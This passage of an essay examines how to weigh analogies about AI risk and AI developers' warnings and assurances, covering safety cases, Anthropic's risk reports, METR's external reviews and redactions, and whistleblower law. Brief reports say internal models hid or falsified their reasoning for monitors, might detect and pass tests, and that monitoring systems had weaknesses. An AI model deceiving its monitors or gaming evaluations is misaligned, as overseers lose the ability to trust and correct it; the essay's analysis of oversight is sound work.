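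The comparison with a reactor helps explain the argument about bottlenecks. In a reactor, fewer than one neutron in a hundred emerges seconds late instead of almost at once, and those late neutrons give operators time to adjust the control rods. Kapoor and colleagues in effect argue that organizations provide a similar delay for AI. It matters whether AI research itself depends on such slow steps, or only the later use of its results.

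An analogy can draw people's attention to one mechanism and away from others. Many nineteenth-century physicists thought atoms gave off light much as tuning forks give off sound, so they searched the light for the frequency patterns a vibrating fork would produce. Quantum theory later gave an entirely different explanation of the light. Researchers who think of AI only as a chain reaction might likewise overlook harms that build up slowly.

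Estimating a probability requires more than a resemblance. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets orbit the Sun, turn on their axes and in some cases have moons, as the Earth does, and concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think they might be inhabited. The resemblance was a fair reason to look for life there, but astronomers can't tell from a single inhabited planet whether life exists on half of all planets or one in a billion. To estimate that, they would need a sample of planets chosen without knowing which had life.

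A single past technology is not enough to estimate the probability that AI will cause a disaster. That requires a reference class, and even a well-chosen one may be too small. If three earlier technologies closely resembled AI and one of them caused a disaster, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 1% to 91%, even if the three were a random sample. Widening the class to all major inventions would give a more precise rate, but those inventions have less in common with AI. No class of past technologies can include one that killed everybody, because nobody would have survived to record it.

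John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant makes the conclusion a little more probable. That may be true, but it leaves the size of the increase unknown. One could also estimate the risk from a tested model of the mechanism, as physicists did when they asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. An analogy may have suggested the model, but the estimate would come from the model itself.

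### Should people stop using analogies?

*analogy bank for ai safety* recommends Matthew Barnett's criticism of AI analogies. Barnett thinks people should rely on them much less. He mainly objects that speakers choose them for the picture they evoke. One researcher compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming at first but tear off its owner's face as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. Either comparison shows that an outcome is possible without showing that it is likely.

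Barnett makes the same complaint about evolution. People worried about AI point out that evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans use contraception, so an AI might also end up with goals its trainers didn't intend. He asks why they don't compare training with how a person learns during a lifetime, which often goes well. He accepts analogies as explanations, and as examples in a reference class if someone has searched for all the relevant cases. Otherwise he wants detailed arguments about AI itself.

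Critics replied that Barnett had used an analogy of his own. He had written that AIs would be "born directly into our society" and grow up among people, which makes them sound like children. Barnett answered that he had labelled the passage as a deliberately evocative picture, not an argument. His defence is fair, but the exchange shows how hard it is to describe a future machine without comparing it to something familiar.

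Another reply is that future AI doesn't exist yet, so detailed arguments about it can't rest on observing it. Extending current trends also relies on a comparison, because it assumes that future systems will resemble today's. An explicit analogy at least makes the assumption easy to find and attack. One critic added that people should judge an analogy by the point it supports, since a textbook can usefully compare an electric field with a shaking string even though the two differ in most ways.

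Barnett is right about how analogies are selected, and his golden retriever example provides a good test. If an equally natural comparison supports the opposite conclusion, neither should change a listener's estimate by much. But his critics are right that dropping analogies altogether would lose some good ideas about what to investigate. The test applies equally to people who are calm about AI, so anyone who compares AI with electricity should explain why nuclear weapons would be a worse comparison.

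### Do analogies change minds?

Field used his survey of AI experts to test whether a short reading would change their views. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, read one of four texts chosen at random, and rated the statements again. The texts were Russell's "Myths and Moonshine", Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and a *Wired* article about blocking malicious uses of AI. The *Wired* article was the comparison, because it mentioned neither AGI nor human extinction.

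The experts became very slightly more worried. They agreed a little less that people overstate catastrophic risks, and a little more that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Field describes the changes as minor, and they weren't statistically significant. Readers of very different texts responded in much the same way. They rated Russell's piece the most plausible and convincing, but it didn't clearly change their minds more than the other texts did.

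The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Of the 111 respondents, only 87 continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.8 points on the five-point scale, chance could produce a gap of nearly half a point between two texts. Before they read anything, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned, which left little room for an increase. Field also didn't check whether any change lasted.

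The result also cannot separate the effect of the chain reaction story from that of Russell's argument about badly chosen goals, because his piece contains both. A better test would give one group of readers the argument alone, a second group the argument with the story of Rutherford and Szilard, and a third group a calming analogy, which none of Field's texts offered.

People who know less about a subject may be easier to influence. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a review by Matthijs Maas, describes a 2011 experiment on metaphors for crime. Participants who read about crime as a "beast" were more likely to recommend tougher policing, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. But most people in both groups still preferred policing.

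Maas collects 55 comparisons for AI, among them a tool, an alien, a brain and a parrot. He is more interested in what each leads policymakers to notice than in which is correct. Policymakers who compare AI to nuclear weapons will probably worry about races between states and the spread of dangerous technology, while those who compare it to electricity will look at how widely people can use it and who benefits. Both sets of concerns could be justified, but a minister with time for one briefing may hear about only one of them.

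The choice of analogy can matter a great deal in court, because judges often decide new cases by comparing them with old ones. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the systems sophisticated collage tools that store compressed copies of their training pictures. Defenders of the technology replied that the systems store no such copies and are more like an inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. The companies look like copyists if a judge accepts the first comparison, but may have done nothing unlawful if she accepts the second. In this dispute, she can at least ask engineers what the systems store.

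Debates about whether to publish powerful AI models have relied on a comparison with computer security. Researchers who publish a flaw in a program often help its defenders, because the maker can then repair it. Maas warns that this may not be true of AI, since some AI systems exploit weaknesses in society that are far harder to repair. People who might believe a forged video, for example, can't be protected by a patch sent out within days, as a program can.

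## What AI developers say about the danger of their own systems

The leading AI companies warn that the technology they are building could cause a catastrophe, and also assure the public that their current models are acceptably safe. Tobacco companies and the makers of leaded petrol gave only assurances, so their history is a poor guide to judging the AI companies' warnings.

Sometimes the same person gives both a warning and a reassurance. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as people intend, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%, while judging current models low-risk. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, reported this in its newsletter that month. The two judgements are compatible because the risk could grow over the decade. If the yearly risk doubled every year and came to 10%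 over ten years, it would be about 1 in 10,000 in the first year. That would still mean 800,000 expected deaths among eight billion people, so whether to call it "low" depends on how much risk the listener will accept.

Warnings and assurances still need to be weighed separately. A company gains if people think the model it sells is safe, but it is much less clear what it gains or loses when people fear the models it may build later.

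### Are the warnings advertising?

A company that warns about its own technology appears to be speaking against its interest, because the warning may frighten customers, attract regulators and be quoted against it in court.

Critics reply that AI companies benefit from fear of their own systems. They argue that investors and customers are drawn to a machine so powerful that it might end the world, and that a rich company can afford safety rules that would ruin a small one. Andrew Ng said in 2023 that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with free, open models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model Claude in a cyberattack, and a US senator called for urgent regulation. Yann LeCun told him he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are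 supposed to restrain.

If the warnings are mainly hype, we would expect companies to give them when they bring in money or favourable rules and drop them when they hurt the business, and executives to sound calmer in private than in public. If the warnings are sincere, they should also appear in private, when they harm the company, and among people with nothing to sell.

If the critics are right that the companies would warn of catastrophe whether or not AI was dangerous, listeners should ignore the warnings rather than take them as evidence that AI is safe.

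### The 2023 statement

The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. It was one sentence long and committed them to nothing, so they had reason to sign whether they were worried about the risk or wanted to hype their products. Hype doesn't explain why Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, because neither had a model to advertise. Hinton had just left Google so that he could speak freely, and Bengio was a university professor, though both may have had a stake in the issue as campaigners.

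Two weeks before the statement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed to a Senate committee that the government license the most capable models. Critics saw an attempt to shut out smaller rivals. But in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". If OpenAI had been using fear to obtain a licensing system, it should have kept asking for one. The reversal doesn't support the view that Altman's fear was sincere either, because someone who feared extinction in 2023 had more reason to want approvals in 2025, when the models were stronger.

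Altman's earlier statements are better evidence because he made them before he had a product, and one of them in private. In February 2015, ten months before he and others founded OpenAI, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May, in an email later released in a lawsuit, he told Elon Musk he thought that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. But Musk was afraid of AI and Altman wanted his support, so Altman had a reason to say what Musk wanted to hear even in private.

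### Warnings that cost the speaker something

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them, but his willingness to lose them is still evidence that he was sincere, since few people would risk that much to advertise a former employer.

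Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Anthropic published its plans to sell shares the following month. Accusing a company of irresponsibility is an odd way to promote it to investors, so this warning is also hard to explain as hype. How much Coxon sacrificed by resigning depends partly on whether leaving meant giving up shares.

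When an employee resigns with a public warning about AI, the resignation is good evidence that they believe the warning, but they may be mistaken. A single resignation is also weak evidence about AI itself. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, each of whom would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning with a public warning in a given year even if AI were safe. The chance of at least one such resignation that year would be about 95%. A listener learns more from how many people leave this way, how senior they are and what they saw.

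Anthropic's prospectus is a useful test of whether the company's warnings are sincere or meant to attract investors, because it was written for investors. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely and is very worried about it, reviewed the document in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He found only a brief mention of existential risk, and thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. If Anthropic thought that talk of extinction sold shares, it missed its best opportunity to use it. It did promote the power of its technology, since Mowshowitz describes its core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. The brief mention of existential risk also counts against the view that the warnings are sincere, because investors were about to own part of the risk and a company convinced of the danger had every reason to tell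 them plainly.

### Doubts among the staff

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in November, is based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in some tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first.

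People risk less by giving these warnings anonymously, but anonymity also lets people speak who would otherwise have kept quiet. Two dozen sources are enough to show that the dispute exists but, like a petition, they can't show what share of the staff is worried.

A company that calls its model too powerful to release could be boasting. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of a language model called GPT-2 because people might misuse it. The decision drew wide publicity, and OpenAI released the model nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. A newsletter essay, aninformedcitizen's *The Drill*, describes a similar scare over a closely guarded model in spring 2026, which security specialists soon judged overblown. But a company can't sell a model it doesn't release, and sources who accuse their own executives of greed are not promoting the company. The companies'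 actions will be more informative than the rumours. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security, and OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. If either company holds back a profitable model for a long time while rivals sell theirs, the revenue it gives up will make its warnings more credible.

### Developers who dismiss the danger

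LeCun has called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence "complete B.S." He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds AI on a different design from language models, which he considers a dead end. The company will look like a better investment if he is right about them. But he held the same opinion for years before he founded it, just as Altman held his before OpenAI.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in January 2026 that respected people had done a lot of damage with stories about the end of the world. He called executives who ask governments for more regulation "deeply conflicted". Huang also has a conflict of interest, since Nvidia sells chips to most AI companies and would lose a lot of money if governments slowed the industry down.

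Huang's complaint that warnings about AI scare investment away counts against the objection that companies issue them as hype. Nvidia profits from excitement about AI at least as much as the companies that train models do, so if the warnings attracted investment, Huang should have welcomed them. If he is right that they deter investment, companies that warn are speaking against their interest, and their warnings deserve more weight than he gives them.

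The same warning can help a company in one place and hurt it in another, so warnings are not always self-serving or always against the company's interest. Executives' general statements about future AI are weak evidence of what they believe, because they risk little by making them. Warnings from people who gave up money or attacked their own employer are much better evidence of what insiders believe, though whether those insiders are right depends on what they know.

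### Safety cases and risk reports

When a company assures people that its current models are safe, it can offer an argument that outsiders can examine, which engineers call a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context.

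A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument connecting them. A developer might claim that its model can't help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Its evidence might be a trial in which biologists tried for weeks to get useful help from the model and failed. The argument would be that if specialists couldn't do it, an untrained person won't. A critic can attack any part, for example by pointing out that the biologists didn't know the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards.

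Aircraft and nuclear engineers have used safety cases for decades, but as Lee and colleagues explain, those engineers start from a precise design and known ways for it to fail. AI developers discover what a model can do after they have trained it, and its behaviour changes with the wording of a request. If a business uses another company's model, the supplier may update it without notice, leaving the business with a safety case for the old version.

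Testing is also less informative if the model can tell that it is being tested, because a dangerous model might then pass as often as a safe one. If so, passing is no evidence of safety, however carefully the developer runs the test. Mills reports that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

Anthropic publishes long risk reports that make arguments of this kind. In the first, from February 2026, it argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate (METR 2026, summary). Anthropic had relied on a small, badly framed survey of its own staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility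 that AI would greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

METR had good reason to distrust a staff survey. In an experiment it published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer.

In the second report, from August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also admitted that the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon had not been running on its contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. The lapse affected 133 million conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August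 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. Any assurance it gave during those months on the assumption that the filters covered everyone would therefore have been wrong, even if sincere.

The admission is credible because it was embarrassing, and it made some readers trust the rest of the report more. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was moderately reassured, provided that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it". That condition matters because, as with Reginald Harris's confession about the cocaine, honesty about one thing doesn't guarantee honesty about the rest.

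### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August report gives a clear example of how a true statement can reassure people too much. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the speed of AI progress, and the company reaches it if AI's help with research doubles the rate at which its models improve. In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

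METR also saw the private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one set of figures in the private report.

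"Less than 2" was therefore Anthropic's honest best guess, but a reader couldn't tell from it whether the figure was 1.2 or 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A reader who reasoned like Grossman's apple buyer might have guessed that the figure was close to 2, since a company with a figure of 1.2 would probably have given a lower ceiling. But most readers don't read a safety report as skeptically as they would a sales pitch.

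In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration, and thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not.

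The same day, METR published its estimate for October. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. They attributed perhaps 80% of the increase to AI. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's employees had said the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. Brinsa points out that people can speed up their own work without speeding up model improvement by as much, since an experiment set up in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run.

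On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amendment to its prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold. The two statements can both be true because the policy covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects.

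Zinner compared three versions of the prospectus. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a large acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Someone who read only the first version would have thought the risk was hypothetical when it had already happened.

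Anthropic's announcement could alarm people worried about safety and please investors, who may want to own the company whose AI builds better AI, so the company's motive is hard to infer. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, which gives the announcement some credibility. But they can't check the forecast, because Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

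Once the threshold is crossed, Anthropic plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for dangerous behaviour by people or models, and publish further reports. Its policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but the company says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A threshold that forces a company to stop is more reassuring than one that mainly leads to more monitoring.

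### What outside assessors add

An outside check can make a company's risk report stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on what the assessor could see and whether the company could change or suppress the result.

METR's terms with Anthropic changed considerably during 2026. For an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could edit, although METR approved the final text. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but had cut nothing. On 15 October, Anthropic announced a stronger arrangement in a post, "An update on independent evaluators". The arrangement gave six METR staff access like that of employees, and Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators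 place inside banks.

| Work by METR | Main access | Anthropic's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, ten working days of testing | Could edit the summary |
| Review of misalignment risk, 20 October | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact, and did neither |
| Assessment of acceleration, 5 November | Eleven weeks of internal data and about fifteen interviews | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |
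| Embedded staff, announced 15 October | Similar to an employee's | No veto, but can require narrow redactions |

OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. If the assessors examine different questions, a listener still has only one outside opinion on each question. Delays matter more as progress speeds up, because a report on a model may appear after the company has started using its successor.

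Two outside nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones affecting systems in use. METR hasn't verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), so the public has to rely on the company's word about the fixes.

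Anthropic doesn't pay METR for this work, but METR says on its website that AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them. It acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticizes redactions. One member of the team that studied acceleration had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's independence, because METR is at Anthropic by invitation and a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

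Doubts about an assessor's independence should weaken its reassurances more than its warnings, because an assessor that is too friendly with the company will rarely give a warning. Suppose the journalist thinks there is an 80% chance that an assessor is as good as the reactor inspector, and a 20% chance that it has become so friendly with the company that it calls 95% of systems safe whatever their condition. If it says a system is safe, her credence in danger should fall from 20% to 8%, instead of the 5% she would reach if she trusted it completely. If it says the system is dangerous, her credence should rise to 76%, close to the 80% she would reach with complete trust.

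METR's finding that Anthropic understated its acceleration is credible. METR might be biased toward overstating it, since people who worry about AI are more likely to work there. But Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they weren't simply confirming what they already believed.

### What redaction leaves unknown

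METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of material removed, which included key intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, details of the bottlenecks in its research, and forecasts for future models.

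Readers therefore know roughly how fast Anthropic was moving in October, but little about whether it will speed up further, because the details of bottlenecks and forecasts are missing. They also can't look for mistakes in METR's reasoning, as Kent did with the collider reports. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so another team might have read it differently.

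Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check and added that the details were commercially sensitive. Both reasons are plausible, and they would lead the company to hide much the same information, so the public can't tell which mattered more. A second group of experts could examine the full evidence confidentially, without helping rivals. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress demand the unredacted report.

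METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check halfway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Secrecy about methods doesn't obviously explain this decision. The split might be commercially sensitive or embarrassing, but either way, Anthropic's statements about how much it invests in safety remain unverified.

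A report on the risks of AI companies' systems can be published without heavy redaction. In the spring of 2026, METR ran a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would escape control. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions.

### Whether employees can speak

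Until May 2024, the silence of former OpenAI employees was almost worthless as evidence. That month, Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that the company had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize it or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, but Piper then published company documents with his signature that allowed the company to take the shares back. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

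Anthropic had used some non-disparagement agreements too. In July 2024 McCandlish said that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that the company wouldn't enforce the agreements against people who raised safety concerns.

Employees released from a gag clause still have reasons to keep quiet. They owe their companies confidentiality, and many own shares that would lose value if the public became alarmed. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report crimes, while much of what worried them was legal.

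California partly filled this gap with a law that took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no law. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

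The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and only if they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone with suitable responsibility inside the company. A programmer who discovers a danger by chance may not qualify. Anyone who goes to a newspaper, as the sources for the November story did, is not covered. The European Union's AI Act extends the bloc's broader whistleblower rules to breaches of the Act from August 2026. Those rules can protect people who go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent, but only when they are reporting a breach of the law.

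A safety researcher in California can report a danger to an official with some protection, but the public doesn't hear about it. From 2027, the state's attorney general must publish an anonymized summary of such reports every year. If employees know about this way of reporting and trust it, a year with few reports will be better evidence of safety than employees' public silence is now.
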